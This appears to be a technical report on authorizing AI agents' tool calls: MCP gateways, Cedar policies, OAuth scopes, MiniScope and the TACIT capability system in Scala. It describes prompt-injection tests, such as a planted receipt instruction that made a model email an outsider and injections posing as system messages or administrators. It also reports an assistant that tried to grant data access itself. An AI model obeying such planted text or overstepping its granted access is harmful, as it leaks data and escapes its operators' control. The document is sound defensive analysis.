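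Many agents now find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to databases, file systems and outside services. Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before the call runs. Microsoft's toolkit adds this check between the agent's MCP client and the tool servers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added a similar check to a gateway that customers rent, and announced it in March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Uppala (2026) built and tested a smaller research prototype, the governed MCP proxy described in *Prompts Don't Protect*.

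When an agent asks which tools exist, Uppala's proxy returns only those that the agent's role permits, so the model never reads about the others. The proxy checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, because an injection could supply the name of a tool that was not on the list. AWS's gateway also filters the list and checks each call.

To test whether instructions alone would work, Uppala gave three small models 200 tasks designed to lead them to use a forbidden tool. Without any guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 per cent of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and told the models to use only those, the rate was 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. With the proxy, the rate was zero by design, because the forbidden tools were not available to choose. The rates without the proxy are probably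 higher than in ordinary use, because the test required the models to call a tool every time.

Filtering changed how well the models did ordinary work. Out of 140 harmless tasks, Llama completed 12 more with the proxy than without it, and Qwen completed 15 fewer. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, so Qwen completed fewer tasks because it behaved differently with a different list of tools. Uppala warns against treating these differences as the overhead of the proxy itself.

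The proxy checks whether a role may use a tool but doesn't examine the arguments passed to it, so it would not have protected the shop with the payment assistant.

### Rules about arguments in Cedar

AWS's gateway can check a call's arguments against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. An example rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a call to a refund tool if the caller is a user of the gateway, the username is John, and the amount is less than 500. The gateway refuses every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The shop could write a rule that allows only acct_MERCHANT_001 as the account for its takings.

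The refund example also contains a small mistake. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the rule requires less than 500, so the gateway would refuse John a refund of exactly $500. A tool that looks for logical errors, like AgentCap's analyser, would not catch this.

AWS provides a tool, Cedar Analysis, that checks policies by turning them into mathematical formulas. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows it detecting a rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, and a pair of rules in which one permits Gold refunds under $100 while the other forbids all Gold refunds under $500. The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, adding a second condition to an exception for limited-edition products narrows the exception, so the new policy allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused,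 even though the change looks stricter. A language model can draft Cedar rules from plain English, and the same analysis then checks the draft.

Some of the facts that a Cedar rule checks, such as the customer's tier, come from a signed token that identifies the user. The model can't alter them, but they can go out of date. If a customer loses Platinum status a minute after receiving a one-hour token, the gateway may keep granting Platinum discounts for another 59 minutes, even though it evaluates the policy at every call.

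### Measured times for the gateways

Uppala timed 1,000 requests for the tool list on a single local machine. The proxy's median time was 1.5 milliseconds and its 99th percentile was 4.4 milliseconds. The database query accounted for about nine-tenths of the median. His claim of less than 2 milliseconds per request holds for the typical request but not for the slowest ones. He didn't separately time the second check, which runs at each call.

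Microsoft's toolkit is faster because it loads its rules into the agent's own process. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) reports that the full set of checks took a median of 0.069 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 0.416 milliseconds on one Windows PC, without network or disk access. Evaluating ten rules took 0.006 milliseconds, while writing a tamper-evident audit log took 68 per cent of the total. These times don't include a lookup in a shared store. If the rules are in files on each machine, a revocation doesn't take full effect until it reaches every machine.

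Microsoft expects the toolkit to add 5 to 50 milliseconds to each message between agents on different machines, mostly for signatures and the network. It calls this range typical but doesn't explain how it arrived at it. Part of the estimate looks high, because Microsoft allows 1 to 3 milliseconds to verify an Ed25519 signature, while AgentCap's whole verification step, including an Ed25519 signature check, took 0.08 milliseconds.

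AWS says that evaluating a Cedar policy usually takes time proportional to the size of the input, but gives no figure in milliseconds. Some rules also make a call wait for a service outside the policy engine. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the Japanese company Classmethod describes a rule that calls Guardrails, AWS's content-screening service, and compares the score it returns with a threshold.

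## Access grants for outside services: OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

A company can put a gateway in front of its own tools and set its rules. But a Google calendar or a Slack workspace runs on another company's system, and that company decides which programs may open a customer's account. A user who gave an agent their password would let it do everything the account allows, and could stop it only by changing the password.

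Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a person's account at another service. The user signs in on that service's own site and approves one or more scopes, which are permissions the service defines, such as permission to read calendar events. The service then issues an access token, a string that the program attaches to its requests. The approval is a grant, and the token is a capability, though often a very broad one.

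Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 without mandatory authentication, because it began as a way to connect programs on one computer, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). OAuth followed in March 2025. The revision described here dates from 28 July 2026.

OAuth in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) involves three programs. The client is the part of the agent's application that sends calls, the MCP server offers the tools, and the authorization server signs the user in and issues tokens. The authorization server may belong to a different company from the MCP server.

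### From a refused request to a token

Suppose an office assistant needs to read a file through a document company's MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The client sends its request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata file, usually together with the scope that the request needs, here files:read.
2. The client finds the responsible authorization server in that file, then downloads the authorization server's own metadata to learn where to send the user.
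3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens the user's browser there. The user signs in and approves the access, and the browser returns a one-time code to the client.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client repeats its original request with the token, and attaches the token to every request after that.

In steps 3 and 4, the client must name the MCP server it wants to use, and the token works only on that server. Every MCP server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass tokens on. Without these rules, a dishonest document company could take the token it received and try it at the user's bank.

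The client also creates a new secret for each sign-in. It sends only a value computed from the secret in step 3 and sends the secret itself in step 4, so anyone who intercepts the code can't exchange it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists another check, new in July, for clients that deal with many authorization servers. If the response in step 3 names its sender, the client must compare that name with the server it meant to use before it sends the code.

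The client needs at least four round trips before the first useful call. If each takes an illustrative 100 milliseconds, four take 0.4 seconds, probably less than the user needs to sign in and read the consent page. This set-up happens once for each server, and afterwards the MCP server only has to validate a token at each call.

### Registering the client

The authorization server must identify the program, or client, that the user is approving. A developer can register a client by hand, but an agent may connect to servers its developer has never heard of. For that case, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends a Client ID Metadata Document. This is a small file that the client's developer publishes at a web address, which serves as the client's identifier everywhere. The file contains the client's name, which the user sees on the consent page, and the addresses where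 an authorization server may send the one-time code.

Of the 2,428 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 1,118 advertised Dynamic Client Registration, an older method in which the client sends its details to each authorization server and receives a new identifier. The July revision deprecates this method. A client that still uses it must store every identifier with the name of the server that issued it, and must register again if a service moves to a new authorization server.

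Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that offered dynamic registration. All of them had at least one flaw, and 96.6 per cent had registration flaws. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. The sample leaves out servers that require manual registration or have strict company controls, so the rate for OAuth servers in general may be lower.

### Refresh, step-up and permissions that pile up

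An access token may expire before an overnight task finishes. The authorization server can issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user again. The server decides whether to issue one, so the client can't count on getting it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that agents make such long-running work more common, although OAuth has supported it for years. The operator has to store the refresh token safely, since it can outlast many access tokens.

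Long tasks also need permissions that nobody foresaw. If the office assistant holds files:read and tries to save a file, the MCP server refuses the call and names the missing scope, files:write. The client then requests a new token, usually by asking the user again, in a process called step-up authorization. The protocol recommends that the server list all missing scopes at once so that the user doesn't have to give several approvals for a single operation.

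The protocol also recommends that the client request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. But the agent also keeps access it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 12 fixed workflows of four to seven steps. It counted the permissions that the agent held but did not need at each step, and added up the counts.

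Granting every permission a task would need at the start gave an average total of 26. Granting each permission when the agent first needed it, and then keeping it, gave 13, all from permissions left over from finished steps. This policy closely resembles MCP's step-up. Withdrawing each permission after its step reduced the total to zero.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mail task. After the agent sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing a planted instruction to send another message to an outsider. The agent sent this second message in all nine runs where the permission to send was still valid, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It completed the legitimate steps in every run.

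This result comes from only one workflow and one model. The researchers had also decided in advance which permission each step required, which a real system has to work out during the task. The result is still a reason to issue short-lived, narrow grants, though this means issuing many more of them.

### What a scope leaves open

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than one transfer with a particular payee and amount. Shorter token lifetimes don't remove this limit. If the shop's payment assistant held a scope for changing the payout account, its token would be equally valid for acct_MERCHANT_001 and acct_ATTACKER_999. An MCP server may require different scopes for different arguments, such as an extra one for payments over $500, but a token with that scope covers every such payment until it expires.

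*Beyond OAuth* proposes deriving permission for exact operations from the wording of the user's task. In the paper's own tests, its system, PAuth, allowed every harmless task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that splitting a task into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permission than the user intended.

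MCP leaves other decisions to whoever runs the software. Authorization is optional, and the OAuth rules apply only to servers reached over the web. A server on the user's computer takes its credentials from its local settings. The protocol doesn't prescribe how an authorization server works internally, so an operator can't infer from its MCP support how carefully it checks access requests.

Sometimes a permitted call returns something that itself gives access, such as a key to another database. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats using that access as a separate decision, because permission to make the call doesn't determine whether the agent may use what it returns.

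### Narrower grants from existing scopes: MiniScope

An operator who can't get permission for a single call can still avoid requesting scopes that are too broad. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of scopes. It reads providers' published documentation, which lists the operations each scope permits, and treats one scope as broader than another if it permits all the same operations and more.

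When a user gives the agent a task, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then chooses scopes by minimising

cost(1) × x(1) + cost(2) × x(2) + … + cost(k) × x(k)

where k is the number of available scopes, x is 1 for a scope that the solver selects and 0 otherwise, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. At least one selected scope must permit each planned call.

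For example, suppose a plan has two calls. Scope P permits five operations, including the first call, while scope Q permits six, including both calls. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately gives P and Q, whose operation counts add up to 11. The solver selects Q alone, with a count of six. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way.

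MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope that the agent doesn't already have. The user can refuse, or allow the scope once, for the session or permanently. The agent receives only a session token. A deterministic check compares each call with the grants for that session, and MiniScope attaches the real credentials after the call passes. An injected instruction to delete an email therefore fails if the user has approved only reading.

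Zhu and colleagues timed the system on requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, they had GPT-5 choose the scopes.

| Type of task | Agent alone (s) | With MiniScope (s) | With GPT-5 choosing scopes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation in one application | 2.92 | 3.04 | 6.49 |
| Several operations in one application | 4.42 | 4.54 | 10.20 |
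| Several operations in several applications | 4.91 | 5.23 | 20.50 |

MiniScope added 0.12 to 0.32 seconds per task, or about 3 to 6.5 per cent. The published summary gives a range of 1 to 6 per cent, and the introduction gives 1 to 7. GPT-5 more than doubled the time because it had to read the permission documentation for every application. In tasks with several applications, it used about 50,000 extra tokens (pieces of text) per request, which cost 6.3 cents.

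These times exclude the wait for the user's approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18 to 60 per cent of requests led to a question, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, a person who makes 50 requests a day would be asked 9 to 30 questions.

The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Those scopes allowed it to change and delete mail, even though the product offered only reading. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors in 2025, so the companies may have changed them since.

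Counting operations is a crude way to measure risk, since a scope that permits one deletion counts as less risky than one that permits five kinds of reading. Google Calendar's scope for reading events only in the user's own calendars permits more operations than its general scope for reading events, so MiniScope also ranks the scope with the more limited reach as the broader one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope doesn't address whether the set of scopes with the lowest total is unique. When two sets tie, their totals don't show which is safer.

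MiniScope also needs a table that links each MCP tool to the provider's operations, because their names often differ, and the operator has to revise the table when the tools or operations change. Since MiniScope works with scopes, it doesn't stop an attack that uses a permitted operation with a different argument.

### A grant for one request

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a much narrower grant. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant access itself.

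In his proposed design, a hypothetical employee named Emily asks the assistant for permission to view a customer's dashboard. The software checks that she works on that customer's account and may request access, then shows her the exact request. When she confirms it, the software records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the only permitted action, which is submitting one request for viewing access.

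The grant expires if the agent doesn't use it. The request system compares the agent's submission with the record, accepts it once and returns a tracking number. If the connection fails after the system has saved the request, the agent can safely send it again, because an identical retry returns the same number instead of creating a second request. A request for another dashboard needs a new confirmation.

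The assistant still can't give Emily access to the dashboard. A separate program holds the credential needed to do that, and it acts only after the designated approver agrees and it has verified that Emily still works on the account. If Emily tells the assistant to let her in directly, the application rejects the assistant's call, because neither her sign-in nor her confirmation makes the assistant an administrator.

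Two extensions of OAuth supply parts of this design. With one of them, OAuth Token Exchange, the agent trades a token that represents Emily for one that identifies both her and the agent acting for her. The application can then tell the agent's calls from Emily's own. If the agent used her original token, the application's log would show only Emily.

The other extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the plain list of scopes with a structured description of the access. Emily's description could have one field for the action, "view", and another for the dashboard's identifier. A payment request could specify a payee and a maximum amount, which would let the shop's bank refuse a transfer to the attacker.

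Each provider that receives such a description needs extra code to interpret and enforce its fields. The organisation still has to decide what Emily may delegate. MCP's core authorization rules don't build on either extension, so an operator who wants a design like Vuppala's has to arrange it with each service.

### The work behind the tokens

Somebody also has to run all this. The following table lists the parts an operator needs and the work that continues after launch.

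| Part | Continuing work |
|---|---|
| Inventory of agents, with each one's purpose, accounts and owner | Find agents that staff create without telling anyone, and assign a new owner when one leaves |
| Storage for refresh tokens, client keys and passwords, out of the model's reach | Replace secrets regularly and after any leak |
| Issue and renewal of grants | Maintain client registrations, repair failed renewals and answer requests for new scopes |
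| Removal of grants | Withdraw access when a task ends, a job changes or an employee leaves |
| Record of approvals and calls | Protect the record from changes and answer auditors' questions |

Removing an agent's access is easy to overlook because no routine event prompts it. When an employee leaves, the personnel department has the person's accounts closed, but an agent can keep running with permissions it inherited from the person who set it up. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, written by a manager at the identity-software vendor JumpCloud, recommends an expiry date for every agent's access and a tested way to suspend the agent. Without a test, a company may discover only during an attack that the agent's credentials are spread across several systems.

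Large companies can move part of the work to their identity provider, the system employees already use to sign in. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension for this. An employee signs in once, and the identity provider checks the company's policy before giving the agent's client a short-lived signed statement. The client exchanges the statement for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server, and the employee sees no consent page.

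In an illustrative company with 200 employees and 20 MCP servers, the extension could replace 4,000 individual approvals with 20 decisions by an administrator. A mistake in one of those decisions would affect every employee that decision covers. The protocol's developers claim that withdrawing an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately, but a token the client already holds could still work until it expires.

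Both sides have to support the extension. According to WorkOS, a vendor of sign-in software, the extension reached a stable version in June 2026, with Okta as the first identity provider and support in Anthropic's Claude products. Services that accept it include Atlassian, Figma and Linear. For services that don't, a company still has to manage approvals one by one.

### Sixty thousand grants a day

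Narrow grants for single operations multiply quickly. Take an illustrative company with 200 agents that each perform 50 tasks a day and need 6 grants per task:

200 × 50 × 6 = 60,000 grants a day

The number alive at any moment is the number issued per second multiplied by the lifetime in seconds. If the agents work evenly around the clock and each grant lasts its full lifetime, the results are:

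| Lifetime of a grant | Grants alive at once | Per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | about 21 | about 0.1 |
| 1 hour | 2,500 | 12.5 |
| 1 day | 60,000 | 300 |
| 30 days | 1.8 million | 9,000 |

If the agents did all their work in eight hours, about 63 of the 30-second grants would be valid at once during those hours, while the number of valid 30-day grants would hardly change. To shut down one agent that uses 30-second grants, the company can stop issuing new ones and wait half a minute. If the grants last 30 days, it has to find and revoke 9,000 of them or block the agent in some other way.

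The computing load is small. Sixty thousand grants a day is fewer than one a second, while Google's Zanzibar peaked at millions of checks a second. At 1,000 bytes per grant, a year's records would take up about 22 gigabytes. Having GPT-5 choose the scopes would cost much more, at $630 a day for 10,000 tasks at 6.3 cents each.

People couldn't review the grants individually. At ten seconds each, 60,000 reviews would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working full time. Staff therefore have to approve rules in advance and leave the individual grants to software, but they still have to handle exceptions. If one grant in a thousand failed and each failure took five minutes to fix, staff would spend five hours a day fixing 60 failures. These failure figures are illustrative too, but they suggest that an operator should worry about how reliably grants are issued well before worrying about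 the size of the database.

### Unused and hard-coded credentials

Many operators do not yet manage short-lived grants. In a count independent of any vendor, Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55 per cent required no authentication, 30.45 per cent used OAuth and 29 per cent accepted a static token or API key, which is a fixed secret that identifies a program to a service and generally works until somebody replaces it.

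Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone could query it for more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found even less use of OAuth in a smaller sample, with 380 of 414 servers lacking it. It also counted 687 tools that run operating system commands and required no credentials, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need to inject a prompt or steal a token.

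Evidence on what happens inside companies comes mainly from vendors. Token Security, a security company, reports that 65.4 per cent of the "agentic chatbots" in its research had never been used, although their credentials still worked, and that 51 per cent of the chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials, which are secrets typed directly into the configuration. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive attributes the hard-coding to convenience, since a fixed key is the fastest way to make a demonstration work.

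Token Security has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figure for hard-coded credentials is consistent with the independent count, in which 49 per cent of the servers that required any authentication accepted static tokens or keys. The two figures measure different things, because a static key can be stored securely instead of being hard-coded. The figure for unused chatbots has no comparable independent check.

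JumpCloud's survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States found that only 21 per cent of organisations had controls for non-human identities, such as agents and service accounts. The figure comes from a vendor and relies on what these leaders said about their own organisations.

### What an audit record has to contain

A company that discovers a suspicious payment or a leaked file needs to know who allowed it. Many systems record only that a service account (an account for software) performed the operation. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, the security chief of the data-security vendor Immuta points out that such a log doesn't show who authorised the access or why. The problem gets worse when one agent passes work to another.

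For Emily's dashboard, an investigator would need a record of her original request, the agent's identity, the exact text she saw and how the system verified her confirmation. The record should also include the approver, the program that changed the permission, the result of the change and any refused calls. When the assistant tries to open the dashboard directly, Vuppala's design logs the caller, the resource and the reason for the refusal, and links them to the original request. The agent must not be able to edit the record.

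These facts arise in several systems, often at different companies, so the entries need a shared identifier. The July revision of MCP documents how to pass such identifiers along with a call using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing work across programs. It also deprecates MCP's own logging feature. An operator can therefore follow a call from the agent to the MCP server and beyond, but has to use its own software to add the approval to that trace.

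## Permissions written into the program: the TACIT system in Scala

Gateways and access tokens check an agent's calls one at a time, during the task. An agent can also write a short program that makes several calls, and a compiler can check that program's permissions before any of it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe TACIT, a system of this kind that they built at EPFL in Lausanne. It uses the programming language Scala.

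An agent connects to TACIT through MCP and sends it a snippet of Scala code. If the compiler accepts the snippet, TACIT runs it and returns the output. Otherwise the model receives the compiler's error messages and can try again. A snippet can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library, whose functions require capabilities. In Scala, a capability is an ordinary value, such as a variable that represents a folder and lets code open the files in it.

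The compiler adds some delay. Capabilities in program code also add work that tokens and gateways don't, because programmers must get each capability to the function that needs it.

### A capability in every signature

Suppose a program reports a month's sales. It has three functions, each of which calls the next, and only the last one reads a file. Without capabilities, the code could look like this:

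```scala
def report(month: String): String =
  "Sales for " + month + ": " + total(month)

def total(month: String): String =
  load(month).trim

def load(month: String): String =
  readFile("/sales/" + month + ".txt")
```

The first line of each function is its signature, which lists the function's inputs, or parameters, and the type of its result. Nothing in the signature of `report` shows that calling it opens a file, and any function in the program could call `readFile`. With a file-system capability, the code becomes:

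```scala
def report(month: String, fs: FileSystem): String =
  "Sales for " + month + ": " + total(month, fs)

def total(month: String, fs: FileSystem): String =
  load(month, fs).trim

def load(month: String, fs: FileSystem): String =
  fs.access("/sales/" + month + ".txt").read()
```

Now a function without `fs` can't read files, but `report` and `total` have an extra parameter only to pass it on. If the last of d functions in a chain needs k capabilities, the signatures contain k × d extra parameters, and the calls between the functions contain k × (d − 1) extra arguments. With four capabilities and ten functions, that is 40 extra parameters and 36 extra arguments. These are the maximum numbers, because a capability that only the fifth function needs doesn't have to be passed any further.

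Adding a new permission deep in the chain is also awkward. If `load` must fetch an exchange rate from the web, the programmer has to add a network capability to all three signatures and both calls. Any other code that calls one of these functions, including the tests, has to supply the new capability too. If that code doesn't have one, its own callers must pass it in, and so on up the call chain. Odersky and colleagues note that, for this reason, moving an existing program to a traditional capability system usually means reworking the whole codebase.

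A programmer could put all the capabilities into one object and pass that instead, which reduces k × d parameters to d. But this would recreate standing authority inside a single program, because `load` would receive every permission in the object, perhaps including the right to send e-mail, when it only needs to read a file.

### Implicit parameters, global capabilities and inferred types

Scala can pass capabilities automatically. The keyword `using` marks an implicit parameter, which the compiler fills in from the surrounding code:

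```scala
def report(month: String)(using FileSystem): String =
  "Sales for " + month + ": " + total(month)

def total(month: String)(using FileSystem): String =
  load(month).trim

def load(month: String)(using FileSystem): String =
  access("/sales/" + month + ".txt").read()
```

The calls between the functions are as short as they were without capabilities. However, all three signatures still list the permission, so the k × d parameters remain and adding a permission still requires editing every signature in the chain.

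A reader who sees only `total(month)` can no longer tell that the call passes on access to files, or which access it passes on. If one block of code opens the sales folder and a block inside it opens the payroll folder, the compiler supplies access to the payroll folder for calls in the inner block. The same ambiguity made Hardy's compiler a confused deputy, but in Scala the programmer can name the capability in the call when there is any doubt.

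A global capability shortens the signatures as well. It belongs to an object that code anywhere in the program can refer to:

```scala
object Office {
  val files: FileSystem = ...
}

object Reports uses Office {
  def report(month: String): String =
    "Sales for " + month + ": " + total(month)

  def total(month: String): String =
    load(month).trim

  def load(month: String): String =
    Office.files.access("/sales/" + month + ".txt").read()
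}
```

Traditional capability systems forbid global capabilities because every function could use them. Scala can allow them because its compiler tracks which code uses which capability. An object that refers to `Office` must declare this in a `uses` clause. If `load` later needs the network, the programmer can add one name to that clause without changing any of the three signatures.

The clause covers all of `Reports`, though, so a reader can't tell from it which of the three functions opens files. Callers also lose some control, because the global capability makes them all use `Office.files`. With a parameter, a caller could give `report` access to a narrower folder or to a folder of test files.

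Tracking works through capture sets. A capture set is the part of a type that lists the capabilities a value can use, and the compiler usually infers it. For example, a programmer can store a small function for later:

```scala
val job = () => Office.files.access("/sales/May.txt").read()
```

The compiler gives `job` the type `() ->{Office.files} String`, which means it takes no input, returns text and may use `Office.files`. A plain arrow, as in `() -> String`, marks a pure function, which can't use any capability. The double arrow in `() => String` allows any capability.

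Inference matters most for general-purpose functions such as `map`, which applies another function to every item in a list. Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025), in *What's in the Box*, explain that explicit tracking of effects would require `map` to have an extra parameter for whatever the supplied function might do, whereas in Scala its signature doesn't change.

However, the inferred set doesn't appear in the source code. If somebody adds a web request to `job`, its capture set grows, but the compiler may report the error far away, where the program passes `job` to a function that accepts only file access. Programmers therefore depend on error messages and editing tools to find out what a piece of code may do.

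### What the compiler rejects

A snippet opens a folder with a block such as `requestFileSystem("/sales") { ... }`, and the capability exists only between the braces. If the snippet returns a function that would read a file later, the compiler rejects it, because the function's type would have to include a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. The grant ends with the block, so nobody has to choose a lifetime for it or keep a list of revoked grants.

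TACIT still has to check paths at run time, because a snippet may compute a file name, and it blocks any access outside the requested folder. But in the published library, the snippet names the folder, web hosts or commands it wants. The compiler restricts the snippet to what it requested, and an operator can limit the request only by doing so in the library. When the needs of a task are known, the operator can prepare an environment that contains, for example, one document database and one output file. Glama's *TACIT*, a directory page for the project, describes a newer terminal agent built on the system, which denies access by default and issues temporary or per-session grants.

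TACIT also protects secrets that a snippet is allowed to process. The contents of files in folders that the operator has marked as classified arrive in a wrapper. A snippet can change the contents only by applying a pure function, and the result stays wrapped. A function that prints an API key or writes it to a file isn't pure, so a snippet that applies one to the contents doesn't compile. When a snippet prints the wrapper, the real text appears on the user's terminal, but the model receives only asterisks.

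Controls on files and web addresses wouldn't catch this kind of leak, because the agent is allowed to read the file and to contact the company that runs the model. The harm comes from sending the file's contents to that company. CaMeL, another system for agents, deals with the same problem by tracking data while a program runs.

A snippet can still have a classified document summarised by sending the text to a second model that the operator trusts, such as one on the company's own computer. The summary comes back in a wrapper. The operator has to make sure that this model doesn't retain the text, since the compiler can't check that.

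The wrapper makes mistakes harder to find. If a function crashes while processing classified text, TACIT hides the error message because it might contain part of that text. The run then looks successful, but the user gets an empty result. Odersky and colleagues therefore tell the model to return an explanation such as "No matching transaction" instead of raising an error.

### Tests with planted secrets

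Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, some of which required working with the secrets, such as summarising an incident report. They combined each task with ten prompt injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were simple notes in the code, while others imitated system messages or contained Scala code for reading the secret files. Another 11 trials had no injection because the user's request was itself malicious. In five, the user asked for secrets directly, and in six the user pretended to have authority, for instance as an administrator replacing credentials in an emergency.

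Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model and type of trial | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
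| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

The injections barely tested the wrapper, since only three of 240 succeeded without it. Most of the difference between the results with and without the wrapper comes from the malicious requests, of which there were only 11. The compiler provides a stronger reason to expect no leaks, because it rejects the code that would cause them, whichever model writes it. The tests mainly show that the implementation works as designed.

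The wrapper didn't stop the agents from doing legitimate work. Sonnet completed 119 of the 120 tasks with the wrapper and 100 without it, and MiniMax completed 108 with it and 106 without. Odersky and colleagues don't claim that the wrapper made Sonnet more capable, but suggest that without it Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

The TACIT evaluation also used AgentDojo's four settings, adapted to the system. No attack succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did with o4-mini. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which AgentDojo's test counted as a success for the attacker. The two models completed about 52 and 56 per cent of the user tasks. These percentages appear to be calculated from the attacked cases, not the 97 clean tasks, and there are no results for the same models without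 TACIT. The test therefore doesn't show how many ordinary tasks fail because of TACIT.

TACIT achieved this mostly by keeping e-mails, files and reviews in wrappers, where planted text couldn't reach the main model. It didn't check who received a payment. The banking function accepts any text as the recipient, so a snippet that pays acct_ATTACKER_999 compiles, as does one that pays acct_MERCHANT_001. The interface also seems to let a snippet use a separate model to extract a payee from a wrapped bill and pay that payee immediately, which leaves the same gap as an AgentCap policy that trusts file contents.

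An operator could close this gap by defining a type for verified accounts and letting only the trusted library create values of that type, and only for accounts on the owner's list. The compiler would then reject any payment whose account is given as plain text. The library would still have to check the account against the list at run time, but no snippet could skip the check.

### Results on ordinary tasks

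Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with standard tool calls on two test suites to see whether agents perform worse when they write Scala. In τ²-bench, an agent helps simulated customers of an airline and a shop while following the company's rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, averaged over ten runs, with standard tool calls before each arrow and TACIT after it.

| Model | Airline (%) | Retail (%) |
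|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 → 45.2 | 53.3 → 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 → 61.0 | 75.1 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 → 58.6 | 74.6 → 75.5 |

All six results are slightly better with TACIT. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the compiler's error messages and the structured data that Scala functions return. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax M2.5 repaired 125 with TACIT and 130 with standard tools. This difference could be due to chance.

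These results are good for typed code but are weaker evidence about permissions. The published airline and retail functions have no capability parameters, so the compiler had little to reject on security grounds. Unlike the agents with standard tools, the agents with TACIT could also combine several operations in one snippet. A fairer comparison would add agents that write code without a permission check.

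### Compilation and retries

Checking a snippet takes less than a second once the Java virtual machine that runs the compiler has warmed up. In τ²-bench, between 0.32 and 7.93 per cent of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and the setting, and those snippets needed an average of 1.06 to 1.39 retries. The worst case was DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks, with about 11 extra attempts per 100 snippets.

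Many of the errors were unrelated to permissions. In some Scala text, a dollar sign introduces a variable, so an agent that writes "$50" instead of "$$50" in a message to a customer may cause a compilation error. Agents also often forgot to handle the case where a value is missing, which the compiler requires.

The added time for a task is roughly

s × t + s × p × r × (g + t)

where s is the number of snippets, t the time to compile one, p the share that need retries, r the average number of retries for those, and g the time the model takes to write a new version. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in 20 snippets, each of which takes five seconds to write and half a second to compile. At the lowest retry rate, compilation and retries add about 10 seconds to the 100 seconds the model spends writing. At the highest rate they add about 22.

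Odersky and colleagues say that the overhead made no material difference to total running time, but they publish no total times. Going by the illustrative figures, the delay is noticeable. Putting five calls in one snippet also saves many round trips to the model, but an agent that writes unchecked code saves just as many.

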